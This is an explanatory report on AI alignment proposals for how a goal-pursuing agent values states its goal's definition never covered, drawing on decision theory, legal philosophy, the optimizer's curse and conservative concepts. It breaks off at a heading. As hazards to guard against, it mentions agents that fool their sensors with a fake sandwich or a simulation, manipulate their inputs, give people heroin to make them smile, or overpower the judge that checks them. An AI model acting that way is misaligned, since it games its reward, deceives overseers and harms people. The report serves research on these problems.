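# Pessimism toward states a goal's definition never covered

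## Goals that are defined for only some states of the world

Pessimism toward uncovered states is a proposed rule for artificial agents that pursue goals. Whoever writes down a goal has certain situations in mind, and an agent that learns about the world, or changes it, will eventually face others. Because a guess about what the goal's author would want in such a situation may be badly wrong, the agent assigns the situation the lowest value it could plausibly have. The proposal is part of research on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Lawyers have long faced the same underlying problem of deciding what a rule requires in a case its drafters never foresaw.

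### From a goal to a function

This report uses several terms from decision theory and reinforcement learning. A *state* is a description of the world at one moment, as complete as the agent's model allows. A *policy* is a rule that determines which action the agent takes, or the probability of each action, given what has happened so far. A *reward* is the number that a goal assigns to a state. The *expected value* of a policy is the average total reward it would bring, with each course of events weighted by its probability. A *posterior* is the agent's probability distribution after updating its earlier beliefs on the evidence. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) formalizes rewards with a function r that gives every state a real number. A sequence of states s₁, s₂, s₃, … has the total reward r(s₁) + γr(s₂) + γ²r(s₃) + …, where the discount factor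 γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) shrinks later rewards.

People have preferences, which yield a reward function only under certain conditions. *Coordinate-free utility theory* (2025) restates the classical result, which goes back to the economist Gérard Debreu. Suppose that a person can rank every pair of alternatives consistently and that her ranking is continuous, meaning that tiny changes in an alternative do not make it jump in the order. Then there is a function u such that she likes x at least as much as y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y). Ranking every pair is the demanding condition, because someone who has never thought about an alternative has probably not ranked it against the others. The theorem then gives her a function only over the alternatives she has ranked.

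In mathematics, a goal defined for only some states is a partial function, which has an output for some inputs and none for the rest. A computer program, for example, may reject an input or run on it forever. Goals are partial because people write them in one *ontology*, the set of objects and properties that an agent's model uses to describe the world, and with particular cases in mind. A *covered state* is one to which the definition, as its author meant it, assigns a value. For an *uncovered state*, the definition gives no value or gives one that the author never considered.

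### Diamond and carbon-14

The standard example comes from *Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment. The goal is to make as much diamond as possible. It seems precisely defined, because the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the person who writes the goal knows atomic physics but nothing about nuclei. In her ontology, atoms are basic objects with a type label, and the label for carbon is 6. Her goal is a short program that counts the type-6 objects bound to four other type-6 objects. It returns a number for every state that her ontology can describe.

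Then the agent discovers nuclear physics. Its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons but may contain no type-6 objects, which would leave the program with nothing to count. The common-sense repair is to let "carbon atom" mean a nucleus with six protons, together with its electrons. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and treats finding a general formula for it as an open problem.

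There is also more than one way to repair the definition. Most carbon nuclei contain six neutrons, but carbon-14 contains eight. It forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon, though it is heavier and radioactive. Half of any sample turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. A crystal of carbon-14 is diamond if "carbon" means six protons, but not if it means six protons and six neutrons. Both readings fit everything the author had in mind when she wrote the goal, and her definition favors neither. More physics would not help her choose. Arbital compares her to a person who has sorted the world into people and things and then meets a chimpanzee. Even if the facts about its brain are clear, how much to care about it is a question of value.

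A crash is the more benign result when a definition doesn't cover a state. The agent might instead keep the label 6 in its new model and attach it to carbon-14 too, since the chemistry matches. The program would then count carbon-14 diamond at full value without any error message. The definition still doesn't cover that state, because its author never considered the case.

Goals learned from examples have gaps, as goals written by hand do. One critic, in the discussion below the Arbital article, objects that the whole problem is an artifact of the diamond example. The critic says the example tempts people to write out a model of the world and point at the valuable part of it, which everyone agrees won't work for real goals. That objection is fair against goals written by hand. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), however, a robot learns a reward of the form w·φ(s), where φ(s) lists measurable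 features of a state and w holds the weight a person gives to each. The person's teaching can leave some of those weights open. For instance, if no demonstration varies how close the robot's arm passes to a laptop, the demonstrations cannot reveal how much she minds. The goal is then undefined where the examples give no information, even though the list of features never changes.

### De Blanc's ontological crises

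Peter de Blanc, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, gave the clearest early statement of the problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). He wrote that an agent's goal may refer to the states or objects of its ontology, and that if the agent replaces that ontology, the goal "may not be well-defined with respect to its new ontology". He called this an ontological crisis, which the agent must resolve before it can plan. His example is an agent that was taught classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a given temperature. The goal defines temperature by the movement of atoms, but in a quantum model atoms are not clearly delimited objects, and the model may not include them.

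An agent can avoid the crisis if its goal refers only to its own inputs, because the set of possible inputs stays the same whatever the agent comes to believe. De Blanc rejected this solution because people who build agents care about changes in the outside world, and an agent may learn to manipulate the inputs that stand in for those changes.

De Blanc proposed translation instead. Let U be the goal, a function on the states of the old ontology O₀, and let φ map each state of the new ontology O₁ to a state of O₀ or a probability distribution over such states. The goal for the new ontology is then U∘φ, which translates a state and then evaluates the result. To find φ, he looked for the pair of maps, one in each direction, that makes the two models simulate each other best. With a good pair, the agent can translate a state into the other model, predict an action's effect there, translate back,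 and get nearly the same prediction as in the first model. The two models' predicted sensor readings should also agree.

In his test case, an agent believes that a corridor has four positions. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to be at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. A simple search found a map from the new positions to the old ones that matches each end to the same end and splits the new middle position almost evenly between the two old inner ones (0.503 and 0.496). The translated goal assigns 1 to the right end and 0 to everything else, as most people would expect.

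The method matches only structure, which is enough for the corridor, where the sensors already mark the valuable spot, but would be less reassuring with carbon-14. A map that pairs states by how they behave would presumably pair carbon-14 with ordinary carbon, since the two bond alike, and a carbon-14 crystal would then get the full value of diamond whether or not the goal's author would have agreed. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and said it required too much computation for large ontologies. In his closing remarks, he described a variant of the problem in which the ontology doesn't change. The programmer has given utilities to only some of the states in a single model, and the agent must extend them to the rest.

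### Three kinds of ignorance

An agent in front of an uncovered state can lack several things at once, and it is easy to run them together.

An AI system may not know what will happen. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the example of a delivery drone that has a harmless goal but sets a pizza down on a highway because its map is wrong. Better observation would fix this without any change to the drone's goal. Probability theory was developed to handle this kind of uncertainty.

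The agent may not know what the goal's designer would say about a state the definition doesn't cover. Marklund and colleagues call this *specification uncertainty* and distinguish it from ignorance of fact. They describe it from the designer's side. With unlimited time, she could write out her preferences in full, but with little time, she is unsure which piece of code would express them. They hold that all uncertainty about the reward function is of this sort. Learning more facts about carbon-14 would not reduce the agent's uncertainty, but talking to the designer might resolve it.

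Or there may be no answer to find. Marklund and colleagues set this possibility aside by assuming that a person can, in principle, specify her own preferences. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that people who make rules have often not settled what they want in every case. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), he imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Cars belong to the rule's core, the cases it plainly covers. Roller skates and toy automobiles fall in its "penumbra," where someone has to make a decision that the rule does not dictate. He explained why in the chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* of *The Concept of Law* (1961). Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of circumstances, so their aim is itself partly indeterminate. They wanted quiet in the park even if that meant excluding cars. Whether they wanted it even if that meant excluding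 children's electric toy cars is something "we have not settled, because we have not anticipated" the question. When the question comes up, they weigh the interests and choose, and the choice makes their aim more definite.

On this view, an agent that asks the diamond author about carbon-14 may get a new decision from her rather than a report of what she already wanted. Economists face the same problem when they measure welfare. Johanna Thoma (2026) points out that the standard theory treats people's attitudes as precise when they are often fuzzy.

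The legal theorist Lon Fuller rejected Hart's picture of a safe core, arguing that the language of a rule could never determine a legal outcome by itself. Schauer (2008) re-examines their dispute in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*. Fuller's counterexample was a truck from the Second World War that some citizens want to mount in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the rule was meant to keep it out. An artificial agent likewise cannot tell a covered state from an uncovered one just by checking whether the words apply or whether the program returns a number. The difference depends on what the goal's author meant, which the agent cannot access directly.

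### Ways to fill the blank

An agent that compares options by number needs some number for the uncovered ones, or else a way to do without. Suppose it can make a batch of ordinary diamond, make a batch of carbon-14 diamond with the same number of atoms, or do nothing. Ordinary diamond is worth 10. Doing nothing is worth 0 and serves as the *reference point*, the outcome fixed at zero so that different value functions can be compared. Carbon-14 diamond could plausibly be worth anything from 0 to 12. An author who insists on stable carbon would give it 0. One who cares about the weight of diamond would give it 10 × 14/12, or about 11.7. The agent thinks that the high readings are much more likely, and its best guess is 11. (A posterior with probability 11/12 on a value of 12 and 1/12 on a value of 0 has exactly that average.)

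| How the agent fills the blank | Number for carbon-14 diamond | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess | 11 | makes carbon-14 diamond |
| Neutral constant | 0 | makes ordinary diamond |
| Floor value | 0 | makes ordinary diamond |
| Refusal to decide | none | asks, or stays undecided between the two diamonds |

Under the *best-guess rule*, the agent compares its estimates of 11 for carbon-14 diamond, 10 for ordinary diamond and 0 for doing nothing, and makes carbon-14 diamond. Under the *pessimistic rule*, it considers the *plausible set*, which is all the value functions that fit what it knows. It then picks the option with the highest *floor value*, the lowest value that any function in the set gives that option. Here the functions differ only in the value they give carbon-14 diamond. The floors are 10 for ordinary diamond and 0 for both carbon-14 diamond and doing nothing, so the agent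 makes ordinary diamond. By its own estimate it gives up one unit of value, but it is protected if carbon-14 diamond turns out to be worthless. Raising the best guess for carbon-14 diamond to 11.9 wouldn't change the choice, because the agent switches only when the floor for carbon-14 diamond rises above 10.

A neutral constant leads to the same choice here only because the floor is also 0. Suppose instead that carbon-14 diamond might do harm, with plausible values from −5 to 12, and that ordinary diamond is unavailable. An agent that assigns carbon-14 diamond a constant of 0 is indifferent between making it and doing nothing, whereas an agent that assigns it the floor value of −5 does nothing.

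The constant has no effect on the agent's choices when the agent cannot influence whether the definition covers the actual world, for instance because that depends on which physics is true. Let p be the probability that the definition fails to cover the actual world, and c the constant. The expected value of an action is then (1 − p) times its expected value if the world is covered, plus p·c. Since p·c is the same for every action, it doesn't affect which action ranks highest. An agent that assigns a constant value to a class of worlds therefore behaves exactly like one that gives those worlds probability zero, according to Arbital. This means the agent plans as though its old ontology were certainly right, however strong the evidence against it.

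Refusing to decide means giving up orthodox decision theory's assumption that every pair of options has a ranking. Lederman (2023) quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann, who in 1962 called this assumption "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms of utility theory. In the example, some plausible value functions rank carbon-14 diamond above ordinary diamond and others rank it below, so the agent cannot rank the two. It can still rule out doing nothing, because all of these value functions rank ordinary diamond above that. The agent must then either choose one of the two diamonds or ask.

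Arbital recommends asking the programmers rather than optimizing a probability-weighted mix of the possible readings. The robot in *Asking Smarter Questions* similarly detects which features its teaching left open and asks about those. But an instruction to consult the programmers depends on some definition of who they are. If that definition uses the old ontology, a change of physics can leave the agent as unsure of what a programmer is as of what carbon is. The critic of the diamond example doubts that this would happen in practice, since whatever process taught the agent what a programmer is could teach it again under the new physics.

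## Why assign a low value instead of a best guess

In the diamond example, the pessimistic agent makes ordinary diamond and, by its own estimate, gives up one unit of value. One reason to accept that loss is that the estimate is probably too high, because an agent that compares many options tends to pick one it has overestimated. The case for pessimism also depends on how bad a mistake would be and whether the agent has enough evidence to form an estimate at all.

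### The highest estimate is usually too high

Suppose an agent has one familiar option, which it knows is worth 1, and 100 unfamiliar options, all worth 0. It estimates the value of each unfamiliar option with a random error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the 100 will be about 2.5 on average, and about 16 will be above 1. If the agent acts on its best guesses, it will pick an unfamiliar option almost every time, expecting about 2.5 and getting 0. With only one unfamiliar option, it would make this mistake 16% of the time.

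Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. The average disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations with three equally good options and about 2 with thirty, according to a passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. It grows slowly after that, to almost 5 with a million options, so an agent that searches more widely is more exposed. Disappointment shrinks when the options really differ, because the best option then often has the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction gives figures for three such options. When the true values lie one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 and the agent picks the best option 73% of the time. When they lie three standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%.

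The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that an estimate can be too high without leading to a bad decision. If the agent knows equally little about every option, correcting for the curse lowers the high estimates but usually doesn't change how the options rank. The choice suffers when some estimates are much noisier than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates this with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is labeled 50, which is exact. The other nine each hold 45 coins, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and the highest label is 60. Someone who picks that box gets five fewer coins than someone who picks the box labeled 50. Uncovered states are like the nine boxes because the agent's estimates of their value are much noisier than its estimates for covered states.

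However, an agent can remove this bias without being pessimistic. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a *prior*, the agent's probability distribution before it sees the estimate. Suppose the true values of the unfamiliar options vary around 0 with standard deviation τ, and the errors have standard deviation σ. If both follow a bell curve, an agent that sees an estimate V should expect a true value of

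V × τ² / (τ² + σ²).

In the example above, the unfamiliar options don't vary, so τ is 0. An agent that knows this expects 0 from each of them and takes the familiar option.

If the unfamiliar options do vary, with τ = 1, the highest of the 100 estimates is about 3.5 on average. The Bayesian agent halves it to about 1.8, picks that option, and gets 1.8 on average, which beats the familiar option. A more cautious agent might also subtract a margin of two posterior standard deviations, or 1.4. It would then value the same option at about 0.4, take the familiar one, and get about 0.8 less on average than the Bayesian agent.

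The Bayesian estimate stays accurate after selection because it already accounts for the data the agent uses to choose. Yekutieli (2008), in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, attributes to the statistician Philip Dawid the principle that the posterior is the same whether someone picks a quantity before or after seeing the measurements. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, simulated 10,000 experiments and looked at those whose measured effects passed a significance test. The raw estimates were too high, while Bayesian estimates with the correct prior were right on average.

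Repeated tests of one thing are an exception. Mudd and colleagues note that if a company tests the same product change several times and looks only at the tests that came out well, even a Bayesian must correct for the selection. An agent that kept re-evaluating one plan and remembered only the high scores would have the same problem.

A bad prior brings the bias back. Yekutieli simulated 100,000 quantities, most of them close to zero, and selected the 932 with the most extreme measurements. With the correct prior, 95% intervals contained the true value for 95% of the selected quantities. With a flat prior, which treats all values as equally likely in advance and so leaves the measurements uncorrected, the figure was only 65%. *Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020) reports Dawid's view that such failures come from the choice of prior, not from Bayesian updating. A bad prior can also make estimates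 too low. When Mudd and colleagues simulated effects with more extreme values than their prior allowed for, the simplest Bayesian method reduced the large ones too much, and in the worst cases it did worse than the raw estimates.

The optimizer's curse is thus a good reason to distrust raw estimates, but it doesn't show that an agent should use the lowest plausible value. The right value for an uncovered state depends on the prior, and where that prior would come from is unclear. Mudd and colleagues, who work at Meta, could estimate theirs from past experiments and check the results against 167 experiments the company had repeated. An agent has no such record for states that its goal's author never considered. *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* similarly argues that Bayesian corrections in charity research are often unrealistic when people understand the uncertainty poorly.

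### When a mistake costs more than a missed gain

One argument for a low prior is that a good state must meet many conditions at once. A livable room needs breathable air, a tolerable temperature, low radiation and much else, and a single failure can make it unlivable. If a room must meet 20 such conditions, and an unplanned change leaves each one met with probability 0.8, independently of the others, then only about 1% of such changes leave the room livable (0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.012).

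The strength of the argument for a low value depends on what the agent changes. Many uncovered states differ only slightly from covered ones. Carbon-14 diamond, for example, doesn't change the room's temperature. Some uncovered states are also very good, such as having anesthesia, which someone writing down her goals in 1750 would not have mentioned. The argument is more convincing for an agent that optimizes hard for a narrow goal, such as making diamond, because it will change anything the goal doesn't mention if that yields slightly more diamond.

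Permanent losses are a further reason for caution. Suppose a change is good with probability p. A good change adds 1 unit of value in every period from now on, and a bad one removes 1 unit per period for as long as it lasts. The agent can act now or wait ten periods, after which the designer will tell it whether the change is good. The discount factor γ is 0.99.

If the agent waits, it gives up ten periods of possible benefit, worth p(1 − γ¹⁰)/(1 − γ), or about 9.6p. If it can undo a bad change after one period, the expected loss from acting now is 1 − p, so it should act if p is above about 9%. If it can never undo the change, the expected loss is (1 − p)/(1 − γ), or 100(1 − p), so it should act only if p is above about 91%. The gain and loss per period are the same size in both cases.

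This asymmetry holds only if the agent can get the gain later. If the designer will never give an answer, an agent that declines the change loses the benefit forever, and the threshold for a permanent change falls back to 50%. Waiting must also be safe, because a doctor who delays an uncertain treatment until the patient dies has caused a permanent loss too.

A best-guess agent can also do this calculation, and it will be cautious when the calculation favors caution. But when p is high, say 0.99, the best-guess agent makes the permanent change, while the pessimistic agent still refuses if it considers the bad outcome plausible at all. Permanent losses justify that refusal only if there is some reason to distrust the 0.99 figure.

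### Maxmin expected utility

Perhaps the agent shouldn't use a single probability. The standard illustration is Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment, which Gilboa and Schmeidler retell in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (working paper 1986, journal article 1989). Urn A contains 50 red and 50 black balls. Urn B contains 100 balls, each red or black, in unknown proportions. A person wins $100 if she correctly guesses the color of a ball drawn at random. Many people don't care which color they bet on but would rather bet on urn A than on urn B. No single probability fits these preferences, because red and black would each have to be less than 50% likely in urn B, but their probabilities must add up to 100%.

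Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that the person has too little information about urn B to settle on one prior. She considers a set of them and judges each bet by its worst expected result. Formally, she values an option f at

J(f) = min over P in C of Σₛ P(s) · u(f(s)).

Here s is a possible state of the world, u(f(s)) is the utility of what f brings about in that state, and C is her set of probability distributions. Decision theorists call this rule *maxmin expected utility* because she picks the option with the highest minimum expected utility. If the distributions in C put the share of red balls in urn B anywhere from 40% to 60%, and a dollar is worth one unit of utility, a bet on either color from urn B is worth 40, while a bet on urn A is worth 50.

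Under the paper's theorem, preferences must meet several conditions to fit the formula. The person must rank all options consistently and without sudden jumps, and she must like option f at least as much as option g whenever f's result is at least as good in every state. Her preference between two options must also stay the same if she mixes each with the same guaranteed result in the same proportion. Ordinary expected utility theory requires her preference to stay the same when she mixes them with any option, not only a guaranteed result.

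The remaining axiom is *uncertainty aversion*. If she likes two options equally, she must like a mixture of them at least as much as either one. A bet on red and a bet on black from urn B are each worth 40 to her, but if she flips a fair coin to decide which color to bet on, she has a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains. The mixture is worth 50. The theorem therefore takes aversion to uncertainty as a premise, and someone who doubts that this aversion is rational will find no argument for it in the proof. Gilboa and Schmeidler do connect their rule to an older one in statistics, Abraham Wald's advice to minimize the largest possible loss when no prior is available. (Minimax regret is a different rule, which compares each result with the best the agent could have achieved.)

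In the diamond example, let each state s be a possible reading of the goal. Suppose carbon-14 diamond is worth 0 under one reading and 12 under the other. If C contains every probability distribution over the two readings, it includes one that puts all the probability on the first. The worst expected value is then 0, the floor value, so the pessimistic rule is the extreme case of maxmin expected utility. A smaller C gives a milder rule.

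#### Objections to maxmin

The agent's choice depends heavily on which set the designer picks. Suppose C allows the bad reading a probability between 1/24 and 1/8. The worst expected value of carbon-14 diamond is then 10.5, and the agent prefers it to ordinary diamond, which is worth 10. If the upper limit is 1/4, the worst expected value is 9, and the agent makes ordinary diamond. The theorem doesn't help a designer choose between 1/8 and 1/4. A defender of the rule can reply that a single prior is no less arbitrary, since raising the probability of the bad reading from 1/12 to 1/5 would change the best-guess agent's choice too.

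A more troubling objection is that assigning a low value can give an agent reason to refuse free information. Suppose a person facing urn B, which has between 40% and 60% red balls, holds a ticket that pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads. She values the ticket at $50, so she would refuse an offer of $45. A friend who has seen both the coin and a ball from the urn offers to tell her, for free, whether they "match", meaning heads with red or tails with black. If they match, the probability of heads becomes the share of red balls. If they don't, it becomes the share of black balls. Either way, the probability now lies somewhere between 40% and 60%, so she values the ticket at the low end, $40, and sells it for $45. Since she wants to keep the ticket before hearing the answer, and knows that either answer will make her sell it, by her own standards she should decline to hear it.

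Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, show that the problem extends well beyond this formula. They consider anyone who prefers betting on a clear proposition H to betting on an unclear one U, and also prefers betting against H to betting against U. Learning whether H and U have the same truth value will undo at least one of those preferences, whichever answer she gets. The proof assumes only that her preferences are consistent and complete and that she ignores possibilities she has ruled out. They argue that she is therefore open to a *money pump*, a series of trades in which she gives up, for no gain, something she could have kept for free.

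Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, argue that each way of avoiding this problem leads to other irrational behavior. A person who doesn't foresee her own change of mind can end up with a worse result than another plan would have guaranteed. One who does foresee it may refuse free information. One who commits to a plan in advance avoids both outcomes, but her later choices may then depend on money she has already spent and can't recover. Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that these are trade-offs that arise naturally when information is ambiguous. His reply has some force for artificial agents, because a designer can fix a whole policy in advance more easily than a person can commit herself to one. An agent with a fixed policy will still sometimes act in ways that look senseless given its situation at the time.

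Al-Najjar and Weinstein also suggest that people avoid urn B out of misplaced suspicion. In daily life, whoever offers a bet with unknown odds may have rigged them, and people carry that suspicion into experiments where nobody could have done so. An agent's search for the best option resembles a rigged bet in that it picks out the states whose values the agent has most overestimated. The agent therefore has a reason for suspicion that the person in front of urn B lacks, although a good prior would also account for this overestimation.

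Information can also lose its value under the pessimistic rule without any change of mind. Suppose the agent can ask the diamond author which reading she meant. It will make ordinary diamond, worth 10, if she picks the bad reading, and carbon-14 diamond, worth 12, if she picks the good one. The floor value of asking is 10, the same as making ordinary diamond without asking, so the pessimistic agent won't sacrifice any value to get the answer. A best-guess agent that gives the bad reading a probability of 1/12 would sacrifice up to 0.83. An agent that uses maxmin with probabilities between 1/24 and 1/4 would sacrifice up to 1.5. Moderate pessimism therefore increases the incentive to ask relative to the best-guess rule, while extreme pessimism removes it.

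### Outcomes the agent cannot yet describe

Maxmin expected utility requires a list of possible states. An agent that has never heard of nuclei can't put "the author wants stable carbon" on its list, so no distribution in its set C gives that reading any weight. Philosophers and economists call this *unawareness*. It differs from ordinary uncertainty, in which the agent can describe every possibility but doesn't know which is true.

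A common way to model states the definition never covered is to add a single *catch-all state* and give it a probability and a value, v. Suppose a familiar plan has a 1% chance of leading to the catch-all state and is otherwise worth 10, while a new plan has a 10% chance and is otherwise worth 12. The familiar plan is then worth 9.9 + 0.01v and the new one 10.8 + 0.1v, so the new plan is better exactly when v is above −10. The choice depends on whether an outcome that nobody can describe is worth more or less than −10, and it is hard to see what evidence would bear on that.

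Setting v to zero assumes that unknown benefits and unknown harms cancel out, which the agent has no grounds to believe. It also can't safely use the average value of the possibilities it knows about, because those aren't a random sample. People tend to think first of possibilities that interest them or that resemble past ones.

The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin proposed in 2013 that people should learn from how surprises turned out in similar decisions. If new technologies have brought more unforeseen harm than unforeseen benefit, people have a reason to prefer plans whose consequences they understand. This gives some support to a precautionary principle, a rule to avoid actions that might cause serious harm even when the evidence is incomplete. But the record also includes unforeseen benefits. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill observe that someone in the Middle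 Ages who wanted to help distant generations would probably have overlooked the benefits of science. And the less a new situation resembles past ones, the less people can learn from the record.

Greaves and MacAskill think the catch-all is good enough. They see failing to think of a possibility as much like failing to know a fact. A later discovery may change the person's estimate, but the earlier choice was still rational given the evidence they had. Critics reply that this assumes the person had a justified value for the catch-all, and that no one has said how to get one.

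Some of these critics would use a range of values instead. If v can be anything from −50 to 10, the familiar plan is better at the bottom of the range (9.4 against 5.8) and the new plan is better at the top (11.8 against 10), so they conclude that neither plan is better. An agent that compares the plans by their worst expected values picks the familiar plan. But the −50 is as arbitrary as any single value, and the agent would pick the new plan if the range stopped at −5.

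The strict pessimistic rule ignores probabilities. If a plan has any chance of leading to a state the agent's goal doesn't cover, it gets a floor value no higher than the value of the worst such state. Doing nothing might also lead to an outcome nobody has thought of, so it gets the same floor, and the rule gives no basis for choosing between the plans. For the rule to be useful, the agent must be able to treat at least some plans as leading only to states its goal covers.

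## How to tell which states the definition covers

To use the pessimistic rule, an agent needs a *coverage boundary*, which separates the states it treats as covered from the rest. It usually has to infer this boundary from a few examples of what the goal's author wanted. If the boundary includes too many states, the agent will trust values that the author never gave, and if it includes too few, almost no plan will stay inside it.

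### Conservative concepts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed that agents learn *conservative concepts*, which are fairly simple rules that fit the examples and admit as few cases as possible. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* gives an example in which someone thinks of a category of numbers and reveals that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it, while 4, 14 and 28 do not. At least four rules fit these answers.

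| Rule | How many numbers it admits | New numbers among them |
|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | infinitely many | infinitely many |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | 7, 9, 11, 15, 17 |
| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | 7 | 7, 11, 17 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | none |

An agent that prefers the simplest rule will choose "all odd numbers" and admit −1 and 9⁹⁹⁹, which have little in common with the examples except being odd. An agent that prefers the narrowest rule will accept only the four examples. Yudkowsky wants a rule between these extremes, but the examples don't determine which one. Moving from odd numbers to primes excludes only 9 and 15, and the designer has to decide whether that justifies a more complicated rule.

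The *burrito problem* applies the idea to a physical task. An AI system sees five burritos and five other objects, and must make a burrito that is safe to eat. The simplest rule that separates the two groups won't involve poison unless one of the other objects was a poisoned burrito. The designer could add a burrito laced with botulinum toxin as a negative example, but the system might learn to avoid only that toxin. She would need more examples for ricin, radioactive iodine, and poisons she has never heard of.

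A conservative concept relies more on the positive examples. None of the five example burritos contains poison, so a narrow rule can exclude poisons that the designer never thought about. The rule can't admit only those five exact arrangements of molecules, because the system has to make a sixth burrito. It will also exclude some harmless burritos. If all five contain beans, the examples don't show that leaving out the beans matters less than adding ricin. The designer can widen the rule by showing the system more varied burritos.

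Yudkowsky would apply the same caution to plans. To make a burrito, a conservative system would buy ingredients and cook them rather than use molecular machines, even if the results looked equally good. It could also flag an unusual step for a person to check. He doesn't regard this as a full solution, since a powerful optimizer may find bad cases inside the boundary. For example, an agent that had learned conservatively to make people smile might give them heroin, which has made people smile before.

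### Causes and observations

Two burritos can look identical to a camera even if only one is poisonous. If the agent drew the boundary of the states the definition covers around images, it would include both burritos. The agent therefore has to draw the boundary around the objects that cause the images, as represented in its world model.

Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, sketch one way to do this. Suppose that an agent's task is to put a sandwich in a room that it observes through a camera and a scale. The designer first puts a sandwich there herself, and the agent records the resulting state of its world model, G. A function φ reduces each state to a short list of numbers, and the agent values a state S by how close it is to G:

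U(S) = −‖φ(S) − φ(G)‖².

The agent could cheat by putting a printed picture of a sandwich in front of the camera and a rock of the right weight on the scale. The readings would match those from a real sandwich unless the agent moved the camera. If φ keeps the information that helps predict future readings after any action, φ will probably differ between the picture and the sandwich.

This fails if the agent connects itself to a simulation that imitates a sandwich perfectly, because no later reading will reveal the difference. Taylor and colleagues therefore suggest also requiring φ to change slowly over time. Just before entering the simulation, the agent could still look at the real room and find no sandwich, so φ is far from φ(G). If φ can't jump, it is still far from φ(G) just after the agent enters. They say the idea needs formal work and testing. A limit on each step doesn't seem to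 prevent φ from drifting slowly toward φ(G) over many steps.

A boundary around causes also depends on the agent's ontology. If the agent's model includes no neutrons, the agent can't distinguish ordinary diamond from carbon-14 diamond.

### Is this only a cautious classifier?

A commenter on the Arbital page asked whether a conservative concept is just a simple classifier that avoids false positives. (A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, and a false positive is a case it wrongly admits.) Another commenter proposed a formula for the quantity such a classifier should minimize:

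100(1 − λ) × false positive rate + (1 − λ) × false negative rate + λ × complexity,

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of simplicity. Yudkowsky replied that every classifier is supposed to avoid false positives. The reason for extra caution, in his view, is that the examples may be ambiguous in ways nobody has noticed. The system then lacks the information to work out what people meant, and should stay very close to the positive examples.

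The number example supports him. "All odd numbers" makes no mistakes on the seven numbers with known answers, so its false positive rate is zero, and multiplying it by 100 still gives zero. The heavy penalty therefore doesn't make the rule less attractive. To get a conservative concept, the designer has to penalize a rule for the unlabeled cases it admits.

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised another objection in *To me, the most natural way…* (2016), suggesting that the system keep a probability distribution over what "burrito" means and make the object most likely to be a burrito. Yudkowsky doubted that this would always be conservative. If the positive examples are fresh burritos and the negative ones are stale, the most probable burrito might be an object fresher than any real burrito. The system might even model the people who label burritos and design a strange object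 whose appearance makes them feel certain.

Suppose the system gives 97% of its belief to the hypothesis that fresher is always better and 3% to the hypothesis that a burrito can be too fresh. An ordinary fresh burrito has a 0.95 probability of counting as a burrito under both hypotheses. An unnaturally fresh object has a probability of 0.99 under the first hypothesis but only 0.10 under the second. Christiano's rule selects the unnaturally fresh object because its average probability, about 0.963, is higher than 0.95. An agent that compares the lowest probabilities instead (0.10 and 0.95) makes the ordinary burrito. Yudkowsky allowed that trying to satisfy every hypothesis might be a form of conservatism, and that maximizing the average might also be conservative in practice. Neither approach helps if the system never considers that a burrito could be too fresh.

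Christiano (2016), in *It seems critical to distin…*, argued that the designer might not have to build in conservatism. Suppose a burrito is defined as whatever a certain judge would accept given enough time, and the designer can actually run this judge. A system rewarded by the judge then has a reason to learn for itself which objects are definitely burritos. Yudkowsky questioned whether anyone could build a judge that the system couldn't take over and that would recognize poisons unknown to the judge's builders. Christiano answered that the judge might need to be only modestly more powerful than the system. If the judge checks 1% of the burritos, it can use 50 times as many resources on each one as the system used to make it, and checking will still use only half as many resources as production.

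With such a judge, the definition would cover every state, so the agent would need no coverage boundary. But someone would have to build the judge first, and Christiano said the biggest open problem for his approach was finding a way for the judge to win against the system.

Taylor and colleagues included conservative concepts among eight research problems. In their example, a system gets 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects as examples, and should then make an ordinary screwdriver rather than a tiny one that is cheaper to produce. One option is to train a second program to tell the system's screwdrivers from real ones, but that program may be so good at spotting differences that nothing the system makes can pass, for instance because the system doesn't have the exact shade of paint. Another option is to copy only the important features of the examples, but this may admit strange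 objects that match on just those features.

They weren't sure that "conservative concept" names a single natural category, but they suggested making the problem more concrete by defining the concept to contain only the unambiguously positive cases. Under this definition, the agent needs a test for ambiguity.

### Likeness to known examples

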